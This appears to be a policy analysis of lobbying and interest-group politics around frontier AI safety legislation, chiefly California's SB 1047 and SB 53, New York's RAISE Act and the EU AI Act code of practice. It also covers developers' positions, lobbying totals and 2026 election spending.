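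In Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), groups respond to each other, and a group's influence depends on how much pressure it produces relative to its rivals. Fifty badly organised firms can therefore beat a public that is even worse organised. Becker also expected groups to fight a policy harder when it wastes more. Suppose an audit duty costs developers $100 million a year. Its supporters have much more reason to defend it if it prevents $300 million of expected harm than if it prevents $40 million, so the wasteful version should be easier to weaken. Rasmusen (1991) credits Peltzman and Becker with showing why a government might adopt regulation that favours consumers, which Stigler had treated as exceptional.

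Becker's argument depends on the public having a reasonable idea of what a rule is worth. That is a problem for frontier AI, where serious people disagree by orders of magnitude about the probability of a catastrophe. Supporters who believe the probability is high will fight hard for a rule even if they are wrong, and they will get no help from members of the public who have never thought about the risk.

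### Who pays and who benefits

*The Politics of Regulation* (Wilson, 1980) sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or are spread over a large one.

| | A small group benefits | The benefits are diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **A small group pays** | Interest-group politics: employers against unions over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: car makers against a new safety standard |
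| **The costs are diffuse** | Client politics: a subsidy for one industry | Majoritarian politics: a national pension scheme |

Frontier safety rules belong mainly in the top right cell. Only a small number of firms build frontier AI systems (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). The rules benefit everybody by lowering the chance of catastrophe, but people will never know if a rule prevented one.

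Wilson expected laws of this kind to be difficult to pass, because the companies that pay for them have much more reason to organise than the beneficiaries do. They pass when a skilled sponsor (a "policy entrepreneur") can rouse the public, often after a scandal. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s is the standard example. Public interest then fades, but companies continue to deal with the regulator regularly. This implies that a frontier AI rule is likely to be more vulnerable after enactment than the vote on it would suggest. Wilson didn't think that capture was inevitable, since sponsors who expect this problem can write strict deadlines into the statute, and the new agency may attract staff who believe in its mission.

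There are two complications. First, the costs may be concentrated but small. If a duty costs a developer $2 million a year and lobbying against it costs $10 million, the developer should accept it unless it expects the duty to last or to become a precedent for stricter ones. Much of the opposition to a mild rule may therefore be an attempt to prevent later rules. Second, a law can create its own beneficiaries. A mandatory yearly audit gives auditing firms a reason to defend the law, which moves it some way towards interest-group politics. A duty to publish a document creates no comparable industry.

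### What a handful of firms lacks

Small numbers can also be a disadvantage for opponents of regulation, because legislators represent places. In a hypothetical legislature with 100 districts, five developers with offices in four districts could offer money and expertise to every member, but only four members would have many constituents who work for them. If a thousand firms were spread evenly, every district would have ten. Those firms might never organise, but if they did, every legislator would hear from a local employer.

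Stigler found some evidence of this in the quotas for cheap imported oil that the US government gave refineries in 1959. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. Small firms evidently had more influence in politics than in the market.

A similar problem arises in the European Union, where the Council usually needs the votes of 55% of member states with 65% of the population to pass a law. A blocking minority must normally include at least four states, so a developer that matters to one national government needs the support of at least three more, and those three may have no large developer at home.

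Companies can make up for a lack of local jobs by promising new ones. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how technology companies settled in Ireland, hired people at high salaries and gave the government a growing reason to keep taxes and regulation light. But they stress that other governments can respond by applying their own rules across borders. If a law covers every large developer that offers a model in a state, moving the head office does little to help a developer avoid it.

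A better option is to rely on other industries' influence in legislators' districts. In *Leveraged Interests*, Stefano Pagliari and Kevin Young (2014) examined who lobbied on financial regulation, including the rules on derivatives that followed the 2008 crisis. Banks were unpopular, but manufacturers, airlines and energy companies also used derivatives to protect themselves against price changes. These companies objected that the new rules would raise their costs, and American legislators exempted many of their trades. Pagliari and Young argue that the financial industry's power depends partly on whether companies in other industries share its objections.

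This evidence shows more clearly that finance had useful allies than that it led them. Manufacturers had their own reasons to object, and their exemption protected their trades but left most of the banks' duties in place. Similarly, a hospital that buys AI services might join a campaign against rules on every user of AI but not care whether five developers must publish a safety framework.

This implies that the strongest opposition would combine a few firms that pay for the organising with many firms that supply local support, and that a simple count of opponents is misleading. Friedman and Heinle (2019) show this in a model of firms that face one uniform policy. Under such a policy, each firm can free ride on the others' lobbying, which gives firms a reason to form coalitions. Because coalitions form and dissolve as conditions change, a more uniform policy can raise total lobbying at some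 points and lower it at others. More competition among the lobbyists who assemble coalitions can also reduce lobbying.

### Why firms break ranks

In the lobbying example, every firm would gain from the same change. In practice, a rule that hurts an industry can help some of its members.

*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) shows that a firm profits from a costly rule if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a large company sells 100 million units of a service. A testing rule adds $1 per unit to its costs and $3 to those of its smaller rivals, and the market price rises by $1.50. The large company makes an extra 50 cents on each unit, or $50 million if its sales hold steady, while its rivals make $1.50 less on each unit.

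The large company gains only if its customers can't switch to an equally good service that the rule doesn't cover. If they can, the price can't rise and the company loses $1 per unit. A frontier developer whose customers could switch to an unregulated open model might be in this position.

Large firms often bear compliance costs more easily. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition. For example, he says that established companies can afford the tests the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs more easily than small innovators can, and that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Olson and Stigler to AI and expects technology-specific laws to entrench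 large incumbents in the same way.

That seems plausible for a licence that every developer must obtain. It is much less convincing for the American state laws, whose heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These laws raise costs for the largest developers and mostly spare their smaller competitors. A large developer that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would ask for a lower threshold, so the threshold it asks for would be good evidence of its motives.

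Salop and colleagues limited their claims for the model, noting that there was little conclusive evidence of companies obtaining environmental or safety rules purely to hurt rivals, and that one rule can both benefit consumers and raise some producers' profits. They also reasoned that if the losers could bid against a rule, the winners would have to outbid them, and the resulting rule would maximise the industry's total profit. This pushes firms back towards unity, because those that gain from a rule may have to buy off those that lose.

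A simpler reason for a developer to break ranks is that it already does what the law requires. A developer that spends $5 million a year on testing and reporting pays almost nothing extra when the law requires them, while a competitor that does neither must spend the full $5 million. The first developer may welcome the law because it stops the competitor from undercutting it. It would still have reason to resist an audit or a large fine, since both would be new to it.

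Reputation can also split an industry, especially where some firms sell to governments, hospitals or banks that want a cautious supplier. Such a firm might lose more by publicly opposing a modest safety law than by complying with it. But a company that endorses a bill can still privately ask for weaker definitions, or let a trade association do it. A public endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the opposition has split. Written comments and proposed amendments are better evidence because they show what each firm asked for.

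### What happened in American rulemaking

Much of the quantitative evidence comes from studies of US federal agencies, which normally publish a draft rule, invite anyone to comment, and must consider the comments before issuing the final rule. Researchers can therefore compare what commenters wanted with how the text changed.

*Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (Yackee 2006) coded whether more than 1,400 comments on 40 rules asked for more or less regulation. The final rules tended to move in the direction commenters had asked for. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) separated business from other commenters. Across more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, only business commenters influenced the final text, and their influence grew as they made up a larger share of the commenters.

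One reason may be that businesses supply most of the detail. Wagner, Barnes and Peters, in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, according to the summary of their findings in The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. An agency has to answer detailed comments because a court may later ask why it ignored them.

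These studies support the idea that organised business has an advantage, but they offer less evidence on whether its numbers or its unity matter. *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee, 2012) addressed this more directly by combining a survey of groups that had lobbied federal agencies with an analysis of how the rules changed. Coalitions were more influential when they were larger and when their members agreed on the message. Size and consensus therefore both seem to help, although a group may remember its campaign as united partly because it won.

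Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied a later stage, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews rules, using a sample of more than 1,500 rules. Lobbying was associated with changes during the review, and change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. They found no similar effect when only public interest groups lobbied. The result fits their expectation that consensus among lobbyists matters. But when only businesses lobby on a rule, no organised supporters are lobbying for it, so the effect of unity among opponents is hard to separate from the effect of having no organised support.

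By contrast, Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not those from business-dominated ones. She analysed comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Coalitions also had more influence when they were larger or richer, and when the subject attracted little public attention.

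Dwidar's result does not necessarily contradict the two 2006 studies, because they measured different things. Yackee and Yackee compared individual business commenters with everyone else, whereas Dwidar compared joint letters with each other. Businesses might do well on average even if a letter from twelve similar companies is less persuasive than one from four companies, two universities and a patients' group. An official can learn something when organisations with different interests agree, but she could have guessed most of what twelve competitors would say about a cost they all dislike.

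### Business loses more often in public

European studies find business in a weaker position. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) used computerised text analysis to estimate the positions of 2,696 interest groups on 56 European Commission proposals. It compared the groups' submissions with the Commission's policy before and after consultation. Groups were more successful when their side was larger than the opposing side and could supply more information, citizen support and economic power. A side's combined resources mattered more than those of an individual group.

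Klüver counts groups as a coalition if they want policy to move in the same direction, even if they never speak to each other. Her result therefore concerns relative numbers among groups that already agree on the direction, and doesn't show that fifty companies with fifty different amendments would beat five companies with one.

*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, 2015) examined 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and the positions of 1,043 groups. It found that business was less successful than citizen groups. Many of the proposals would have increased regulation, so companies were defending the existing law against the Commission, the Parliament and citizen groups together. Companies did better where there was little conflict. As with the state laws, whether a company counts as successful depends on the baseline. A company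 that wanted no law, faced a strict proposal and got a mild law did worse than it would have with no law but better than it would have under the proposal.

Businesses may even tend to lose on the issues that unite them. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith studied issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position between 1953 and 1996. Business tended to unite on broad, ideological questions such as taxes and labour law. Voters also paid attention to these questions, and legislators followed public opinion and election results. Companies had more room to get their way on narrow questions that affected a few of them. Unity can itself attract attention, because it lets journalists and politicians present a dispute as business against the public.

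Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why voters' attention matters by comparing the politics of hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters mostly ignored the subject, so managers could rely on their expertise, their access to officials and their seats on the working groups that drafted the rules. Politicians gained little by opposing them. Culpepper calls this situation "quiet politics". When voters start to care, a politician can win support by opposing managers, and the managers' technical expertise gives them less influence.

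The same law can attract wide public attention at one stage and little at another. A vote on whether to regulate AI at all may get national coverage, while the later question of what counts as a reportable incident may interest only a few lawyers. If Culpepper is right, opponents who lose the vote should expect to win back some of what they lost when the definitions are written, unless an accident draws public attention to them.

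### Correlation and influence

None of these studies randomly assigned lobbyists to rules, and groups choose which rules to lobby on. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions in US rulemaking are more successful when they mobilise more members of Congress, but he warns that groups may launch pressure campaigns when they already expect to win. A coalition could then appear powerful because it joined a cause that was already likely to win.

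Public attention creates a similar problem for any estimate of the effect of unity. Suppose officials weaken 70% of rules that get little public attention and 20% of rules that get a lot, whether or not the opponents are united. Suppose also that 80 of 100 rules with united opponents get a lot of attention, compared with 40 of 100 rules with divided opponents. Officials will then weaken 30 rules in the first group and 50 in the second. Unity will seem to help rules survive, although it has no effect in this example. Smith's findings can be interpreted this way, and he largely accepts this interpretation in his argument about public attention.

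Comparing drafts with final rules can also miss influence. In her 2012 article on *ex parte* lobbying, Yackee argues that groups often shape a rule before the agency publishes a draft, and sometimes keep a proposal off the agenda. A draft that changes little may have been weak from the start. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Rachel Potter discusses her finding that agency officials also act strategically, using their control over the process to insulate rules from outside pressure.

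A reply to a comment also does not prove that the comment had any effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments accompanied no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited a comment to reject it, probably to protect the rule in court. The paper also cites Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match an industry's wishes without being the result of capture. The industry might have been right, or the official might already have held the same view.

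The evidence that opponents influenced a rule is stronger when the official's earlier position is on record, the change came after the lobbying, the new text uses the opponents' distinctive wording, and nobody else had asked for the change. Comparing several provisions of the same bill also helps. They share a governor, a legislature and much of the same publicity, so differences in their outcomes are more likely to reflect who opposed each one. Even then, legislators may have dropped a duty because it was badly drafted.

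### Predictions for frontier AI rules

The theories and studies suggest several predictions that the record of an AI law could contradict:

- **Number of developers.** Once one or two large developers are willing to pay for lobbying, a few more should make little difference. A duty that two developers oppose should fare about as badly as one that six oppose in the same terms.
- **Allies in other industries.** Companies with employees in many districts or member states should make a larger difference. Rules that also burden the businesses that use AI should therefore suffer more delay than rules that burden only its developers.
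- **Cohesion.** Within one bill, legislators should more often remove the provisions that all the large developers want changed in the same way. If they remove provisions that split the developers just as often, cohesion probably matters little.
- **Existing practice.** Developers should be most divided over duties that some of them already perform, such as publishing a safety framework, and most united against large fines and outside audits. The publication duties should survive better.
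- **Public attention.** Most dilution should happen in quiet periods and in technical text. A serious incident should make further dilution rarer even if the opponents stay united, and if it also divides them, legislators should be able to pass duties that they had earlier dropped.

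## Who opposes frontier rules and where they disagree

Most of the companies and associations that fight frontier AI rules say they want a single federal law, and few say they oppose all regulation. They disagree about what the law should require and whether states should be free to act until Congress passes one.

### Who the actors are

The frontier developers (mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI) have the most direct stake because the duties fall on them, but their businesses differ. For years, Meta released its leading models with downloadable weights, so it could not control how people used them afterwards. A rule that made developers answer for later misuse would have hurt Meta more than it would have hurt a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

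The chip maker Nvidia has an indirect interest in frontier rules, since it sells less if its customers train fewer models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. But Nvidia also lobbies on export controls, 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

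The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been one of the most persistent opponents of frontier AI rules, even though most of the startups it funds are far too small for the state laws' heavier duties to apply to them. This may be because it also holds shares in large developers, or because it fears later laws more than the current ones. When California enacted SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised its treatment of startups but objected to the precedent of states taking the lead.

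Companies that build products on other firms' models are far more numerous, but they have given little money. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 to the side opposing state rules, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). That is less than a thousandth of what the main opposing group raised in 2025. These companies have helped the opposition more by signing letters. The startup investor Y Combinator organised a letter against SB 1047 from well over a hundred startups in 2024, and executives from Airbus, ASML and other European companies asked the EU in July 2025 to pause parts of the AI Act for two years.

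The organised supporters also vary. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047. State attorneys general care mainly about keeping their own powers. Forty of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The letter allied them with the safety groups on preemption but did not commit them to any frontier rule.

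### Positions on each rule

The entries below come from letters and public statements. A dash means a company's position is unconfirmed, and Illinois's SB 315 has no column because the companies' positions on it are unconfirmed. The last column shows who signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the AI Act, so a signature is only a rough guide to its view of the law.

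| Actor | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Asked California to accept federal or EU commitments instead | Supportive at signing; wanted a federal law | Signed |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed | Supportive at signing; wanted a federal law | Signed |
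| Google | Opposed | — | — | Signed, with objections |
| Meta | Opposed | Called the enacted law a positive step | — | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | — | — | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical; wanted federal rules | Opposed | — |
| Trade associations | TechNet, Chamber of Progress and California Chamber of Commerce opposed | The same three opposed | AI Alliance opposed | CCIA Europe asked for a pause in the AI Act |

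The developers became less hostile between 2024 and 2025, but the bills also became milder. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, spoke well of the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul agreed on changes with the legislature, so their support is poor evidence that they would have accepted the version the legislature first passed.

Associations opposed frontier rules more consistently than their members did. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM helped found, told New York legislators in June 2025 that the RAISE Act was unworkable. Its members also include universities, some of which may have had no view on the bill. An association's letter therefore does not show that every member agrees.

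### Any rule, or just state rules?

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opened in August 2025, is the best-funded opponent of state AI laws. When it launched its first candidate advertisements that December, it said it would support candidates who favoured a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta's committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, aimed partly to counter state regulation.

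Companies that say they prefer federal law to state law can want very different things. A company that would accept an equally strict federal rule in place of a state one objects to complying with many different laws. But if there is no federal rule, a company that wants Congress to cancel the state rule without replacing it is asking for no rule at all, even if it says it supports a national framework. The most informative question is therefore what federal duties a company would accept in exchange for preemption of state law.

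OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have left some outside scrutiny in place, but both arrangements were voluntary. Anthropic also preferred a federal law, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state rules because Congress had nothing ready to replace them.

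The Senate's 60-vote requirement makes this difference important. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that after the November 2026 elections, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes. He presented this as a reason to build a broad coalition. But the requirement also lets a group with 41 allied senators block a strict federal law while still saying it wants a federal law. It also protects the state laws from a bill that would cancel them without replacing them.

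### Registered lobbying

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million.

Those last three figures add up to $5.79 million, yet *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts the companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a tax-code definition of lobbying, while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. The increase in spending is clearer than the exact total, with POGO finding that the three companies spent 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

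Much of this growth came before the security incidents of July 2026 became a political issue. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already spent a combined record of $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter. They spent $3.64 million in the third, about 15% more.

None of these totals measures opposition to frontier rules. Anthropic's third-quarter filing also covers children's online safety, export controls and electricity costs for data centres, according to Infobae. The company lobbies for some of the rules that other companies resist, so adding its spending to Meta's would combine money from opposing sides. State filings in California and New York don't isolate spending on frontier rules either, because they list the bills a company lobbied on without dividing the money among them.

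The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than in 2023. Meta declared about €10 million. These totals cover every digital law, including those on competition and privacy, so probably only a small share concerned the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

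### Rival election committees

The companies and their executives put much more money into elections, mostly through super PACs, US political committees that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but cannot coordinate with them.

Leading the Future's money came from very few people, as Olson's theory would predict. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million. These gifts total $75 million, more than half of the $140 million in commitments the group had announced.

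Its main rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. A linked nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donation on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a donation that covers a group's other work lets the group spend more of its remaining money on candidates.

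| Network | Position | Money | November 2026 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Spent at least $54 million | 41 of 48 congressional candidates won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter safeguards | Spent over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 congressional candidates won |
| Meta's four committees | Candidates friendly to AI; opposition to state AI rules | Received $65 million, of which they refunded $25 million | In California, three of the five legislative candidates backed by one committee are new members |

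The first two rows use NDTV Profit's figures. Stan gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The larger totals may be higher partly because they include other contests, such as Florida's race for governor, where Leading the Future spent $2 million or more. The information on Meta's refunds comes from The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

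The biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, which opposes state rules, spent more than $8.1 million to make an example of Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who held similar views and had also campaigned on AI safety.

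The spending may still have worked as a threat to other legislators, but the evidence is mixed. Weigel (2025) argued in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the early attacks helped Bores by making him better known. Bores's defeat cannot explain why New York weakened the RAISE Act, because Hochul signed the amendment three months before the primary.

In other primaries, Leading the Future did well with less money. It spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, who won in Illinois, and $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, who all won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who held off a progressive challenger in North Carolina.

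In November, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In the largest exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

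Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. The candidates it supported also didn't always agree with it. Byron Donalds, whom it helped to become governor-elect of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. Some of its advertisements didn't mention AI. One in Texas promoted a candidate as a Trump conservative, which may help to elect an ally but doesn't give him a public mandate to cancel state safety laws.

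California's results are harder to interpret. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million on legislative races, and Grow California spent $24 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). At least nine business-backed Democrats won, many against union-backed candidates. Most of the victories were in safe Democratic districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026).

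Not all of this money counts as opposition to frontier rules. Grow California's main funders are the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, and Larsen has called for a halt to new data centres until there is more AI regulation. Airbnb helped pay for one of the most expensive Assembly campaigns. The new members may be friendlier to business generally, but their views on an audit requirement for five or six developers are mostly unknown.

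### How united the opposition was before July 2026

In 2024, the opposition to SB 1047 was large and fairly united. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the main trade associations all wanted the governor to veto it, though they gave different reasons, including the risk to open models and the case for federal rules. Anthropic and Musk were the main exceptions among developers, and Anthropic's support was lukewarm.

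The milder SB 53 divided the industry. Anthropic endorsed it, OpenAI asked for a way to comply through other commitments, and the trade associations opposed it. By early 2026 the division extended to election spending. OpenAI's president was funding one political network, and Anthropic was supporting its rival. In Europe, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's AI code of practice, while Meta rejected it. The French developer Mistral signed the code but also joined the July 2025 call to pause the AI Act.

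Developers were therefore divided over publication and reporting duties well before the July incidents, which would make sense if some of them already published frameworks. They agreed much more on wanting one national law, but that agreement was weaker than it looked. Anthropic would not give up state rules for an empty federal framework, while Andreessen Horowitz and the associations put much more weight on stopping state rules. The opponents were well funded but had not agreed on what should replace the rules they wanted removed.

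### Does support for regulation serve the supporters?

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture at the expense of startups. His suspicion is reasonable in principle, because regulation can favour large companies and Anthropic helped shape the laws it later supported.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which exempts smaller companies from the law's main duties. This is a good answer to the criticism about startups.

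SB 53 may have given Anthropic an advantage over other large developers, because Anthropic had already published a safety framework and the law may have cost less prepared competitors more. But the amounts are too small to explain why Anthropic would spend $40 million on a group that campaigns for such laws. An extra $5 million a year each would barely affect rivals worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

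A more plausible selfish motive is Anthropic's reputation with customers and with recruits who worry about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could also sincerely want stricter rules but fear losing customers if it adopted them alone. In that case the law would help it by binding competitors to the same precautions, which is also what the law's other supporters want. Evidence that could distinguish these motives is scarce. The best evidence would be Anthropic spending money to defend a duty that cost it more than it cost its rivals.

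OpenAI's position is harder to defend as consistent. The company spoke in favour of the RAISE Act when it was signed, while Brockman, its president, jointly funded a network that spent millions against Bores, one of the act's authors. Brockman's gifts were personal, and he later dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. He said the committee had become a "distraction" at the company, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Still, a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next bill would probably have given more attention to the $8 million campaign against Bores than to OpenAI's statement of support.

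## Duties removed before a bill is signed: California, New York and Illinois

SB 1047 would have given California more control over frontier developers than any American state has today. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to hire an independent auditor. The law California passed a year later does not include the shutdown requirement, the release ban or the audit requirement.

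### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing could have been fined $100 million for a first offence, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But the Attorney General could have sought this fine only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it allows a fine when a large developer fails to publish a required document.

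SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to check whether customers planned to train a covered model, and it would have created a Board of Frontier Models to set auditing standards. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. European legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties for computing providers.

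Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had already weakened the bill to reduce opposition. Amendments in August 2024, several of which Anthropic had requested, removed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties for unsafe practices before they caused harm or imminent danger. They also dropped criminal penalties for false statements to the state and replaced a planned new agency with the smaller board. They limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, exempting those that other people had downloaded. These concessions won Anthropic's cautious support, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

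One of the main arguments against the bill was that Congress should act instead. In February 2024, ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, warned of conflicting state rules in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* and called for a national standard that would override them. ITIF rejected Wiener's view that federal action was unlikely, but by autumn 2026 Congress had not passed such a standard.

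Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also intervened against the bill, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls unusual. Nancy Pelosi, also a Democrat, opposed it separately. None of them had a formal role in the decision, but their opposition probably made it easier for Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to reject his party's bill without appearing to side only with industry.

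Newsom accepted only part of the opponents' case in his veto message. He agreed that the bill could hold back innovation, but said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act. He objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, applied strict standards to basic functions, and was not based on empirical evidence. He also complained that it missed small but dangerous models, an objection that would, if anything, justify a broader law.

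Newsom's stated reasons probably do not fully explain the veto. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the computing threshold he had criticised and added a revenue threshold for its main duties, so it does no more to cover small, specialised models. The biggest difference between the two bills is how much they require of large developers. A fairly united opposition made the veto easier, but the decision was Newsom's own, and his message does not show whether any particular opponent changed his mind.

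### What SB 53 lost in September 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any particular bill but favoured disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation, an approach it called "trust but verify".

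Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The new text required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 10–0.

Most of the cuts came in amendments dated 5 September, six days before the committee's next hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that they were intended to address the opposition's concerns. The main changes were:

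- no mandatory independent audits;
- a maximum fine of $1 million instead of $10 million;
- a revenue threshold of $500 million instead of $100 million for the main duties;
- no whistleblower protection for contractors;
- no duty to report some kinds of incident unless they cause actual harm;
- confidential summaries for the state, instead of public disclosure, of the risks from models that developers use internally;
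- no power for the Attorney General to adjust which developers the law covers.

Excluding contractors matters because many of the outsiders who test or audit models work under contract. This exclusion and the loss of the audit leave California's officials heavily dependent on what developers and their employees choose to tell them.

Opponents seem to have caused most of the September cuts to SB 53. The working group's expert advice shaped the bill's general approach but does not explain the cuts. The committee noted that the audit requirement had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and the group had also wanted mechanisms for updating the thresholds.

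It is harder to say which opponents were responsible. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless amended. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI also lobbied against it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI*. The higher revenue threshold did not help companies of that size, so it was more likely a concession to smaller developers and their investors. The largest companies benefited most from the lower fine and the lack of an audit requirement.

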